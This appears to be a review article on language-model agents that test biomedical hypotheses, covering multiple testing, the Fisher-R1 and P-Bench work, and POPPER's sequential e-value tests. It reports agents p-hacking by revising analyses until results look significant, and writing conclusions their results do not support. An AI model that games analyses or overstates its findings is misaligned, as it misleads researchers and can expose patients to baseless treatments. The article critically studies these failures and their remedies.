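# Automated hypothesis testing by language-model agents in biomedicine: p-hacking, unsupported claims and untestable questions

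## How an agent tests a biomedical hypothesis and where it can go wrong

Automated hypothesis testing uses software to answer a scientific question statistically, with little human work. In biomedicine, that software is increasingly an analysis agent, a language model that writes and runs code on a dataset over several steps and reports a conclusion. For example, a researcher might upload a table of blood measurements and diagnoses and ask in plain English whether a certain protein is associated with a certain disease. The agent cleans the table, picks a statistical test, runs it and writes up the answer.

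The best-known of these systems is Biomni, which a Stanford group released in 2025 and described in the journal *Science* in July 2026. In the preprint, *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the agent 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype. One user gave it more than 450 files of glucose, food and activity data, and it found patterns in 40 minutes; Jure Leskovec, the senior author, estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours. In its first nine months, the agent ran 100,000 workflows for more than 15,000 scientists, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026).

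Newer systems include a research workbench that Anthropic launched in June 2026 (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026) and OpenScientist, an open-source agent that *Nature Medicine* published in November. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) tried OpenScientist on five biomedical case studies in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*. The medical reference service epocrates reported in *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026) that Biomni can give plausible but wrong outputs, and that its makers stress that a scientist has to verify the work. Verifying it requires some understanding of what a statistical test can establish.

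### The logic of a test

A hypothesis test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Here, that means people with and without the disease have the same average level of the protein. Even if this is true, the averages in two samples will differ a little by chance. The p-value is the probability, if there were no effect, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the protein and the disease were unrelated, about three in a hundred samples would show a difference at least this large. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a chosen threshold called the significance level, usually 0.05.

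The rule can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error is declaring an effect when there is none. At a significance level of 0.05, the chance of this error is one in twenty when the null hypothesis is true. A Type II error is missing an effect that exists. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists, so it equals one minus the Type II error rate. With a fixed number of patients, a stricter significance level leads to fewer false alarms but more missed effects.

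A statistically significant difference can still be very small. In *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026, March preprint), an agent compared diseased and healthy neurons from eight brain donors. It included the gene TMEM175 in its proposed mechanism because the difference was significant, although the gene's activity differed by only about 1%. The analysis also counted many cells from the same donor without accounting for their similarity, which tends to make small differences look more certain than they are.

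Statistical significance also does not show that one thing caused another. A confounder is something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, they will have more lung disease even if coffee is harmless. An analyst who has smoking records can adjust for smoking. An unmeasured confounder still biases the estimate, and a larger sample makes the misleading p-value smaller without removing the bias.

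### Twenty markers

Take a cohort, a group of people whom researchers measure and often follow over time, with 20 blood markers. Suppose none of the markers has anything to do with the disease or with the other markers. An analyst tests each one at 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36%. The chance of at least one false finding is the remainder:

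1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

That is 64%, in a dataset with nothing in it.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each marker must reach 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false finding falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%, if the markers are independent, and stays at or below 5% even if they are correlated. The stricter threshold also reduces power, the chance of detecting a real link. If a test at 0.05 had an 80% chance of detecting a marker's real link to the disease, the same test at 0.0025 would have a chance of about 41%. Fields that run thousands of tests at once, such as genomics, therefore often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of declared findings that are false.

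Every such correction depends on the number of tests the analyst ran. A report of one marker with p = 0.02 reads the same whether the analyst examined only that marker or chose it as the best of twenty. The same problem arises when the analyst runs twenty versions of a single analysis, with different exclusions or adjustments. The versions share most of their data and tend to agree, so the risk of a false finding is usually below 64%, but still above the 5% that the reader assumes.

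### From the question to the written conclusion

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of the agent's task. The agent receives a question, a dataset and a description of the data, but no method, and must return a p-value and a decision on the null hypothesis. It works in a loop in which the model writes a piece of code, the computer runs it, and the model receives the output (such as a summary table, a warning or a test statistic) before writing the next piece. Biomni adds a separate language model that selects the relevant tools and databases, and a numbered plan that the agent drafts and revises as results come in.

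OpenScientist's developers were unusually open about what can happen during an agent's analysis. They gave the agent data on 325 people from SEABIRD, a community study of Alzheimer's disease, and asked it to carry out the analyses in the study's grant proposal. One aim was to find which blood protein best predicts whether a brain scan will show amyloid, the protein deposits typical of the disease. They ran the agent ten times while refining their instructions.

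An agent first turns a question into something the data can measure. This step fails if the available dataset can neither support nor refute the question, which makes it untestable. SEABIRD's aims were clear and the data suited them. An example from the Biomni preprint is less convincing. A researcher gave Biomni wearable-sensor files from 30 people and asked whether they held "biologically meaningful thermogenic patterns", meaning patterns of heat production. The agent inferred meals from glucose spikes and reported that temperature rose afterwards by 2.19°C on average, with individual values from −0.11°C to 15.56°C. Huang and colleagues read the differences between people as a sign of distinct metabolic types. But the sensors measured skin temperature, and a meal does not plausibly warm the skin by 15°C. A coat, a warm room, a loose sensor or a walk in the cold might explain such a large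 change. Unless the dataset also records such things, it cannot show whether the differences come from metabolism or from these other causes.

Next, the agent has to decide which column is the outcome, who counts as a case and which variables to adjust for. In SEABIRD, it took its threshold for a positive scan from the published literature, although the study had already set its own. Either threshold might be defensible in another study, but changing the threshold moves people from one group to the other, which changes the p-value.

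How an agent cleans the data can determine the result. OpenScientist at first read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no scan on file as having a clear scan. It also treated duplicate records as separate participants, which makes a sample look larger than it is.

The agent then chooses a statistical test. Miao, Mu and colleagues give an example from cancer genomics, in which the agent tested whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, the share of the sample that is cancer cells. A few extreme data points dominated the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still ran a linear regression. Its code was sound, but the regression returned a highly significant association and the agent reached the wrong conclusion. A Spearman test, which uses the rank order of the values and so limits the influence of extreme points, gave no significant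 result.

Once the agent has a p-value, it can stop, or go back and change any earlier choice, such as a threshold, an exclusion or a test. Going back can lead to p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance without disclosing or correcting for the others. By default, OpenScientist runs ten rounds of analysis, each shaped by the findings of the last. Roberts and colleagues list among its weaknesses that it did not correct for multiple testing across rounds.

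In the last step, the agent writes its conclusion and may make an unsupported claim, which is a statement that its own computed results do not justify. OpenScientist described its findings as true of the whole SEABIRD cohort, although the file covered only the participants who had a confirmatory scan. Such errors are easier to make because OpenScientist writes its final report from stored summaries, not from the data. Biomni's showcase includes a subtler case. Biomni analyzed 227 nights of sleep records from ten people and found that sleep was most efficient on Wednesdays and less so on Sundays, and the preprint offers stress before Monday as one possible reason. The records measure how long and how well people slept, but not stress.

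After Roberts and colleagues corrected the instructions and removed the duplicates, OpenScientist's answer on SEABIRD agreed with a separate human analysis that ranked the same form of the protein tau first. They could make those corrections because they knew the cohort and had a human result to compare with. A user exploring an unfamiliar dataset has neither advantage.

### With and without intent

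P-hacking is sometimes deliberate. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) starts from an opportunistic researcher who wants a particular finding and tries the reasonable choices in sequence until one gives a significant result, knowing how many attempts failed.

Many analysts who produce inflated results do not know they are doing so. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible analyses of the same data, which can give different answers. Suppose an analyst plots the data, sees two odd values, drops them for a good reason, runs one test, gets p = 0.03 and reports all of this openly. With slightly different data, the same analyst would have kept those values, or transformed the variable, or looked at women only, and the p-value does not account for those other possible analyses. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named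 this the garden of forking paths in 2013. An agent works in a loop, interacting repeatedly with one dataset. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points to theoretical work on how such repeated interaction can fit the conclusions to chance patterns in the data, even when no single step looks unsound.

Motive does not affect the error rate. The p-value is equally misleading whether a user pushes an agent towards a wanted answer or the agent drifts there by revising its code after each disappointing output. But the remedy depends on motive, because rules against misconduct can deter deliberate p-hacking but do little to prevent errors by an analyst, human or machine, whose every choice was reasonable.

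### What agents change

Selective analysis is much older than language models, which have mainly made it cheaper. When each new attempt took a statistician a week, tedium alone limited the number of attempts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents each fitted 100 candidate models and chose one to report. The questions came from social science (immigration and support for the welfare state) and health research (coffee, teenage mental health, gut bacteria and body weight). An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so twenty attempts would cost less than $35. OpenScientist's runs typically cost less than $10.

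The abandoned attempts may also be lost from view. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026), a working paper that argues from cases and earlier literature, calls this invisible forking. An AI assistant does not remind the user how many specifications came before, and the conversation makes each new one feel like an improvement on the last, although it is just another draw from the range of possible results. This describes an ordinary chat window better than it describes the specialised platforms. Biomni saves its code, figures and logs, OpenScientist records every analysis, and Anthropic advertises "auditable artifacts" in Claude Science. Such a record can be more complete than any a human analyst keeps.

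Readers usually see only the report, which is a separate document from the record. Miao, Pritchard and Zou stress that a selected analysis can use standard methods, sensible adjustments and reproducible code, so a reviewer who has only the final text often cannot tell that it was one of many. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), on systems that automate whole research projects, addresses this problem in its audit for selective reporting by giving the checker the code and logs of every attempt along with the finished paper.

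An agent's polished prose can also hide a weak analysis. Weak analyses by inexperienced people used to look weak, which helped the reader. Ashton describes a hypothetical case in which a health insurer's staff ask an AI assistant whether a care programme cut costs. The assistant compares the change in costs among programme members with the change in another group, a method that works only if costs in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the programme. It reports a significant saving with a narrow confidence interval and a confident paragraph of interpretation. But the file covers only two periods before the programme began, too few to check for parallel trends, and the comparison group comes from an insurance product with different rules for processing claims. A plain table of average costs would have given readers the same information but persuaded far fewer of them.

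Humans also overstate results, as in the OpenScientist preprint, which tested the agent on gene data from a blood cancer after shuffling the disease labels to remove any true signal. According to the abstract, the agent distinguished true signal from the randomised data, but the discussion reports that some hypotheses kept their statistical support after the shuffle. The *Nature Medicine* version more carefully describes an attenuated signal in the randomised controls.

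Automation could also improve on human habits. In an early post, *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman noted that people check their own assumptions too little, partly because it is hard to keep many possibilities in mind at once. She suggested building assistants that track those assumptions and interrupt the analyst at the right moment. Agents can rerun an analysis many times with little effort, so they can be used to test how fragile a result is as well as to hunt for a significant one.

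### Why biomedicine is exposed

Much biomedical data comes from large cohorts that many groups share, such as the American health survey NHANES and the American Gut Project, both of which Miao, Pritchard and Zou used. Each team corrects, at best, for its own tests and not for those that other teams ran on the same people. Agents will add a great many such tests.

The number of variables makes this worse. In one Biomni case, the agent looked for correlations among 652 lipids, 731 metabolites and 1,470 proteins, with 147 blood samples for the lipids and metabolites but only 20 for the proteins. There are about 2.5 million possible pairs between molecules of different types. Even if no pair were truly related, testing them all at the 0.05 level would yield about 125,000 significant correlations. Biologists know enough about most molecules to give a reasonable explanation for almost any of them,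 and a language model trained on their papers can do the same.

Confounding is also hard to avoid in biomedicine because most cohorts are observational. People choose their own diets, and doctors give drugs to patients who are already ill. Records may include age, smoking and income, but they often omit why a doctor chose one drug over another. When an analysis reaches a wrong conclusion, laboratories can spend months working on a false biomarker, and a false drug target that reaches a clinical trial exposes patients to a treatment with no basis.

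### Five views on the remedy

Researchers who accept most of this still disagree about what to fix. Some think agents mainly lack statistical judgement, and that training on problems with verified answers will teach them to choose the right test. Others would let agents keep testing but combine the evidence so that the Type I error rate stays under a set limit however often they look, as the Stanford system POPPER does. Others would set the hypothesis, variables, test and pass criteria before anyone, human or agent, sees a result. A fourth group would have a separate evaluator or a fixed check in code, rather than the agent that ran the analysis, decide whether a finding may be reported. A fifth would have researchers run many defensible versions of the analysis instead of one and publish the whole range of answers.

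## The case for training agents to choose the right test

An agent can run a single test, report it honestly and still be wrong because it picked the wrong test. Correcting for repeated testing does not address this error, and neither does committing to a plan in advance if the plan names an unsuitable test. Researchers who want to train agents in statistics argue that these errors are common, that problems with known answers can measure them, and that practice on those problems can reduce them.

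*Fisher-R1* makes the fullest case for this view. Miao and colleagues measured the errors and then trained a model to avoid them. Their leading example is the tumour study, in which GPT-5.4 ran a linear regression even though it had identified the outliers. Regression fits a line by minimising squared distances, so one remote point can pull the line towards itself. Suppose 99 tumours show no relationship between mutation count and purity, and a hundredth lies 20 standard deviations above the mean of the others in mutations and 3 above it in purity. A regression on all 100 gives a correlation of 0.26 and a p-value of about 0.01. A Spearman test compares only rankings, and the outlier ranks first in both, so the correlation falls to 0.03 and the p-value rises to about 0.77. Analysts of tumour data should expect points like this, because some cancers lose the ability to repair their DNA and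 accumulate huge numbers of mutations.

### Reproducing published analyses

In an earlier experiment, agents had far more help and still made errors of judgement. Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility*, chose five highly cited Alzheimer's studies that used data from the same American research network. They gave a team of agents each study's abstract and methods section, a slightly newer copy of the data and a list of the relevant columns. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had to reproduce 35 findings reported in the abstracts. On average, they approximately reproduced 53.2% of the findings in each study.

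The agents did better on the direction of a result than on its size. One study reported that 71.6% of white participants and 57.9% of black participants met a set of criteria for mild cognitive impairment. The agents also found a higher rate among white participants, but their figures were 48.9% and 41.3%. They used six cognitive tests instead of the study's twelve and did not adjust the scores for demographic differences. For another study, they left age, sex and education out of a regression. Dobbins and colleagues compared 14 methods across the five studies and judged the agents' version justifiable in eight cases, mostly where the study had used a common test such as a chi-square.

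Nearly half of the agents' attempts to run code also failed, often because of a wrong column name, but the agents fixed all of these errors. Ordinary coding practice teaches agents to respond to errors that the computer reports, and it reports a wrong column name but not a missing adjustment for education. This is a good argument for training agents specifically in statistics. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the agents were capable of, because two of the five papers referred readers to earlier publications for details of their methods, which the agents did not have.

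Newer agents attempt larger reproductions. In *BixBench3* (2026), which scores agents on recreating the outputs of published computational biology studies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both averaged about 0.46 out of 1. That figure excludes three tasks on which Opus 5 broke the required output format, for instance by changing column names. Including those tasks lowered its score to 0.41 and placed it seventh, but formatting errors are weak evidence of poor statistical judgement.

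### P-Bench

An agent reproducing a published analysis can take the method from the paper. Miao and colleagues withheld the method in P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from economics, biology and medicine. A hidden answer key holds the correct p-value and decision for each task. In one task, the agent must test whether mutations in the gene PTEN are associated with metastatic disease, using data on colorectal tumours from 2,396 patients and accounting for basic demographics. The correct p-value, 0.0146, comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, adjusted for age and sex.

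The tasks come from economics papers, cancer genomics papers and biostatistics teaching materials. Miao and colleagues used an AI pipeline to rerun the original analyses, discarded those that did not reproduce, and had reviewers with statistical training audit the rest. The tasks cover 17 families of methods, from the t-test to Cox regression, which models the time until an event such as death. No family makes up more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent cannot do well by always using the same test.

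P-Bench has 203 easy tasks and 222 hard ones. A task counts as hard if its method needs careful specification or if Miao and colleagues planted a fault in the data. Traps across the benchmark include outliers and clustered observations, such as several measurements from one patient that a naive test treats as coming from different patients.

One score requires only the right decision at the 0.05 level, and the strict score also requires a p-value close to the one in the answer key. If the key's p-value is 0.20, anything from about 0.075 to 0.43 counts as close. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that each model solved in a single attempt. The two Fisher-R1 models are trained versions of the Qwen-2.5-Coder models listed above them. 7B and 14B stand for 7 and 14 billion parameters.

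| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: strict | Hard: decision | Hard: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1 | 26.3 | 37.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 76.9 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
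| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.4 made the right decision on 58.3% of the hard tasks, a poor result given that a coin toss would get half of them right. Some models scored below 50%, probably in part because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Miao and colleagues also report how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On this measure, Fisher-R1-14B scored 81.1% for decisions on hard tasks, but three coin tosses would score 87.5%, so the measure is of little use for yes-or-no decisions.

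Models also do worse at running tests than at answering questions about them. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older models on 404 statistics questions. The best model, GPT-5.1, answered 68.6% correctly. Every model did worse on questions that required it to run an analysis with software than on textbook-style questions. Zhu and colleagues also examined 38 questions that one model failed and another solved. They attributed 74% of the failures to statistical mistakes, such as misreading a p-value, and the rest to engineering mistakes, such as a badly formatted input.

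### Training Fisher-R1

Training needs far more problems than experts can write and check by hand, so Miao and colleagues simulated them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a simulation program for each of 27 statistical methods. The team then varied the scenario, sample size, effect size and wording of the question to produce 8,642 tasks. Some tasks have no effect, and others have results close to the significance threshold. The answer key is the result of the intended test on the simulated data, even if that result is a false positive, so the model learns to reproduce a sound analysis, including its occasional errors.

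Claude Sonnet 4.6 also produced 4,611 worked demonstrations. In each one it explored the data, checked the assumptions of a candidate test, ran an analysis and drew a conclusion. Miao and colleagues trained the Qwen models to imitate the 3,851 demonstrations that passed their checks. One check required the demonstration to reach the same decision as the key.

Reinforcement learning followed. The model attempted each task eight times, a program scored the attempts, and training made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in the above-average ones. An attempt scored zero unless it contained reasoning, code and a readable answer. Otherwise its reward was:

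reward = 0.9 × closeness + 0.1 × decision

The decision term is 1 if the model made the same decision as the key and 0 if it did not. Closeness compares the two p-values after converting each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve at which that p-value falls:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

closeness = exp(−|z(reported p) − z(key p)|)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose the model reports p = 0.04 and the key is 0.20. The z-scores are about 2.05 and 1.28, a difference of 0.77, so closeness is exp(−0.77), or about 0.46. The model also wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, so the reward is 0.9 × 0.46, or about 0.42.

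The p-values are converted to z-scores because raw p-values bunch up near zero. A drop from 0.6 to 0.5 hardly changes the evidence, but a drop of about the same size from 0.1 to one in ten billion changes it enormously. The formula treats all z-scores above 5 as equal.

The decision carries so little weight that a wrong one can score higher than a right one. If the answer key gives a p-value of 0.04, a report of 0.06 scores about 0.76 even though it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, while a report of 0.0001, which is on the right side, scores about 0.24. This is sensible, since 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly the same evidence, and a model that reports 0.0001 has probably analysed the data quite differently.

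### What the training changed

On the hard tasks, training raised the 14B model's share of right decisions from 51.5% to 65.8%, above GPT-5.4's 58.3%. On the strict score, Fisher-R1-14B led GPT-5.4 by only 2.5 points, or about six tasks out of 222, and each model's score varied by more than 1.5 points between runs. GPT-5.4 made more right decisions on the easy tasks. But Fisher-R1-14B is small by current standards and anyone can download it, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere.

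The skill carried over to real medical and economic data, even though the simulated problems included stories about web servers and laptop batteries. Imitating the demonstrations alone raised the 7B model's strict score on hard tasks only from 13.2% to 14.3%, and lowered its score on easy ones. Reinforcement learning alone raised the hard score to 25.2%, and the two together raised it to 30.6%.

Miao and colleagues also examined one attempt at every task by the 7B model before and after training. Strict successes rose from 124 to 212, mostly because operational failures, in which the run itself broke down, fell from 185 to 36. Errors in choosing a method fell from 50 to 29. Among runs without operational failures, the success rate was 52% before training and 54% after. This comparison slightly disadvantages Fisher-R1, which completed many tasks, probably harder ones, on which the original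 model broke down. But it suggests that much of the headline gain came from learning to complete runs.

Training improved the choice of test. Among runs without an operational failure, method errors fell from 21% to 7%. On tasks that called for a Spearman correlation, as the tumour data did, the model's successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55. It remained weak on tasks with planted data faults, where its strict score rose only from 12% to 23%. The team found no case in which Fisher-R1 made every choice correctly but got the p-value wrong. Its remaining errors were in choosing what to compute, which is what we would expect if the view is right.

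### Newer models

The newest models Miao and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from spring 2026, and general-purpose models have improved quickly since. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests models on 129 simulated problems in genomics and related fields, each requiring several correct choices in a row. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours (OpenAI, *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, 2026). GPT-5.4 solved 8.9% of the problems, GPT-5.5 12.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 37.1% for the new model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

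The failures resemble the tumour example. Li and Ho describe models that notice a warning sign but treat it as a minor data-cleaning issue and continue with a method it should have ruled out. In one problem, doctors' decisions to start a drug depend on a biomarker that the drug then changes. GPT-5.5 accounted for when each patient started treatment but fitted an ordinary Cox model, which cannot handle this feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol used a standard solution, weighting patients by how likely they were to start treatment given their current biomarker. Li and Ho's reading of selected runs suggests that the stronger models improved mainly at acting on what they noticed.

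*SleuthBench* (2026), which is not specifically biomedical, found a similar split. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.5% on questions about faults in a data table and 45.3% on questions about how the variables affect the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.8% and 71.9%, respectively.

Other recent results suggest that choosing a good method is no longer the main difficulty for the best models. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), agents search a simulated biobank for proteins that would make good drug targets. Claude Opus 5 based its final choices mainly on Mendelian randomisation in 57 of 60 runs. This method uses inherited variants near a protein's gene as a natural experiment, and it suits the problem well. Opus 5 also checked that the variants were strong enough to use in 59 runs. Yet no agent averaged more than 2.87 points out of 15 for rejecting misleading proteins and naming the bias that made them misleading.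 Opus 5 named one such bias, reverse causation, in which the disease changes the protein, in 31 of 42 runs, compared with 4 of 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The leading agents in *DrugTargetWorld* used different methods, and no family of methods had a statistically detectable link with success. These agents differed from the weaker ones in how they revised their hypotheses. With so few runs per agent, a modest advantage for one method could have gone undetected, but the result does not favour training built around choosing tests. *NIBench* (2026), on brain imaging, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made their errors even later in the process, when they weighed the evidence after obtaining reproducible numbers. A reward based on the p-value would not have caught those errors.

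### One answer key per task

P-Bench has one answer key per task, as if each task had one right analysis. Real data often allow several, and competent analysts may disagree about which to use. Li and Ho argue that this makes many biology benchmarks look harder than they are, because an agent can fail by making a reasonable choice that the designers did not consider. The problem grows with the number of steps in the analysis. If each of six steps has a 10% chance that a defensible choice leads to a different answer, a flawless analyst would match the key only 53% of the time.

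Li and Ho used simulated data so they could check that reasonable variations in method still gave an accepted answer. Even then, outside reviewers found defensible methods that would have been marked wrong. For instance, the grading for a problem about ancestry at first required the analyst to assign each stretch of DNA to a single population, and Li and Ho changed it to accept probabilities as well. They sent 84 problems for outside review and withdrew two over fatal flaws.

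The difficulty also affects P-Bench. One of its tasks is to test whether seriously ill patients in a coma are more or less likely to die in hospital than a reference group. The data cover 9,105 patients, but the analysis behind the answer key uses only 5,732, after filtering and handling missing values. A careful statistician might estimate the missing values instead and keep more patients. The key's p-value is 0.0001. An analyst who got 0.00001 would fail the strict score, although both results lead to the same conclusion.

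Training can build such preferences into the model. One simulated task from Miao and colleagues compares response times from two groups of web servers. The answer key is p = 0.018, from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives 0.071 and counts as the naive answer. Response times are heavily skewed, so the rank test is a reasonable way to answer the task's question of whether the distributions differ. But a hospital that wants to know whether a treatment raises its total costs needs the average cost per patient, however skewed the costs are. Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of the reward because several methods may be defensible. An answer still loses marks if its p-value differs from the key, and the t-test would score about 0.52 here.

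The decision score is more forgiving because different methods often lead to the same decision. GPT-5.4 made the right decision on 58.3% of the hard tasks but came close to the answer key's p-value on only 30.5%. Some of that gap may come from defensible alternative methods, but P-Bench cannot measure how much.

### The tests behind the final answer

A score based on the final p-value also does not reflect how many tests the agent ran first. An agent that runs one suitable test gets the same mark as one that runs six and reports the test that looks most credible. P-Bench logs the code, so someone could count the attempts, but neither the score nor the reward uses that count.

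The reward discourages the crudest form of p-hacking. If the p-value in the answer key is 0.20, an agent that keeps trying tests until it gets 0.04 earns a reward of 0.42 instead of 1. Training on tasks with no effect should therefore make a model less inclined to hunt for significance, at least when it has one stated hypothesis and a single test to report. Miao and colleagues did not test whether this holds when a user hopes for a particular result.

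Biomedical researchers often give an agent a large dataset and no single hypothesis to test. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that P-Bench covers only one hypothesis at a time and does not assess correction for multiple comparisons. An agent with a perfect score on P-Bench could choose the right test for every blood marker in a cohort and still report false findings because it did not correct for the number of tests. Miao and colleagues offer Fisher-R1 as an aid to human statistical review, not a replacement for it.

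## The case for sequential tests that control false findings

One way to handle repeated testing is to let the agent continue but combine its results so that the overall Type I error rate stays under a set limit. The Bonferroni correction suits this poorly because it requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and the agent decides after each result whether to run another.

Lindon, who works at Netflix, makes a strong case for this approach in a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*. Agents look at data as it accumulates, launch follow-up studies on borderline results and report the results that remain. When each finding prompts the next hypothesis, an early false finding also affects later work. Lindon concludes that formal statistical guarantees are "the only protection available". The article's examples come from software companies, which release an update to a small random group of devices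 and compare them with devices running the old version. An agent analysing existing biomedical databases lacks the new data and randomised comparison that each of these experiments provides.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Ordinary p-values do not combine well when earlier results influence later tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that their guarantee may no longer hold once an analyst takes past rounds into account. For example, Fisher's combined test merges several independent p-values into one. If an analyst applies it after each of up to three valid, independent tests and stops as soon as the combined p-value falls below 0.1, the chance of a false finding is about 18%, not 10%.

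An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis of no effect is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null in a game that is fair if the null is true. In a fair game, a bettor who starts with $1 will have $1 on average at the end, so finishing with much more is evidence that the null is false. If more than one bettor in ten finished with at least $10, the average would exceed $1. An analyst who rejects the null only when the e-value reaches 10 will therefore be wrong at most 10% of the time when there is no effect.

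The bettor can stake all the winnings on the next bet, which corresponds to multiplying e-values, and can stop betting at any point. The average stays at or below $1 as long as each bet is fair given everything the bettor already knows.

A formula called a calibrator turns a p-value into an e-value:

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (or tends to be larger), and the average of this formula over that range is exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of about 2.2, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. Reaching an e-value of 10 in one test requires a p-value of 0.0025, which is 40 times stricter than the usual cutoff at a significance level of 0.1. The test loses power in exchange for letting analysts choose when to continue or stop.

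### How POPPER works

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this mathematics. Jure Leskovec, Biomni's senior author, also co-wrote the paper. POPPER is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists cannot prove a hypothesis but can try to refute it. A user supplies a significance level α and a hypothesis in plain English, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". Interleukin-2, or IL-2, is a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

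For biological hypotheses, POPPER has 22 tables with about 85 million records. They include GTEx, which records gene activity in human tissues, the GWAS Catalog, which links genetic variants to traits, and BioGRID, which lists interactions between genes or proteins. Each round goes as follows:

1. A design agent proposes a narrower hypothesis that one of the tables could test, then criticises and revises its own proposal. It sees the tables' schemas (their names and columns, with an example row) and the p-values from earlier rounds. It cannot query the data, so it cannot choose a test by looking for a significant result first.
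2. A relevance checker, which is another call to a language model, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1.0. Low-scoring proposals go back to the design agent.
3. An execution agent writes and runs Python code to carry out the test, and returns a p-value.
4. A fixed formula converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into a running product.

If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER stops and declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a maximum number of tests. At α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10. The ZAP70 run took four rounds:

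| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

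Huang and colleagues leave the third row blank. Their final figure of 30.78 follows only if the failed round is counted as p = 1, which gives an e-value of 0.5. Without that round, the product would be about 61.5. They describe the algorithm as setting failed tests aside, but the log of another run shows that the execution agent entered p = 1 for a test it could not carry out. Entering p = 1 is cautious because it makes a hypothesis harder to validate, and the ZAP70 hypothesis passes either way.

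### Why the error rate should stay below α

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. First, if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every narrower test must also be true. For example, if ZAP70 has no influence on IL-2, its activity must not correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes. Second, each e-value must average at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given all the data that the agents used in earlier rounds. This assumption also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data. Third, the decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.

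The proof is short. Let Eᵢ be the running product after round i, with E₀ = 1. If the main null hypothesis is true, then so is the null hypothesis in each round, and the new e-value averages at most 1 given the past. Therefore:

average of Eᵢ given the past = Eᵢ₋₁ × (average of eᵢ given the past) ≤ Eᵢ₋₁

On average, the product never grows. By a standard result, Doob's optional stopping theorem, no rule for stopping that uses only past results can change this, so the final product E also averages at most 1. Markov's inequality, the formal version of the argument about bettors, then gives:

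P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (average of E) ≤ α

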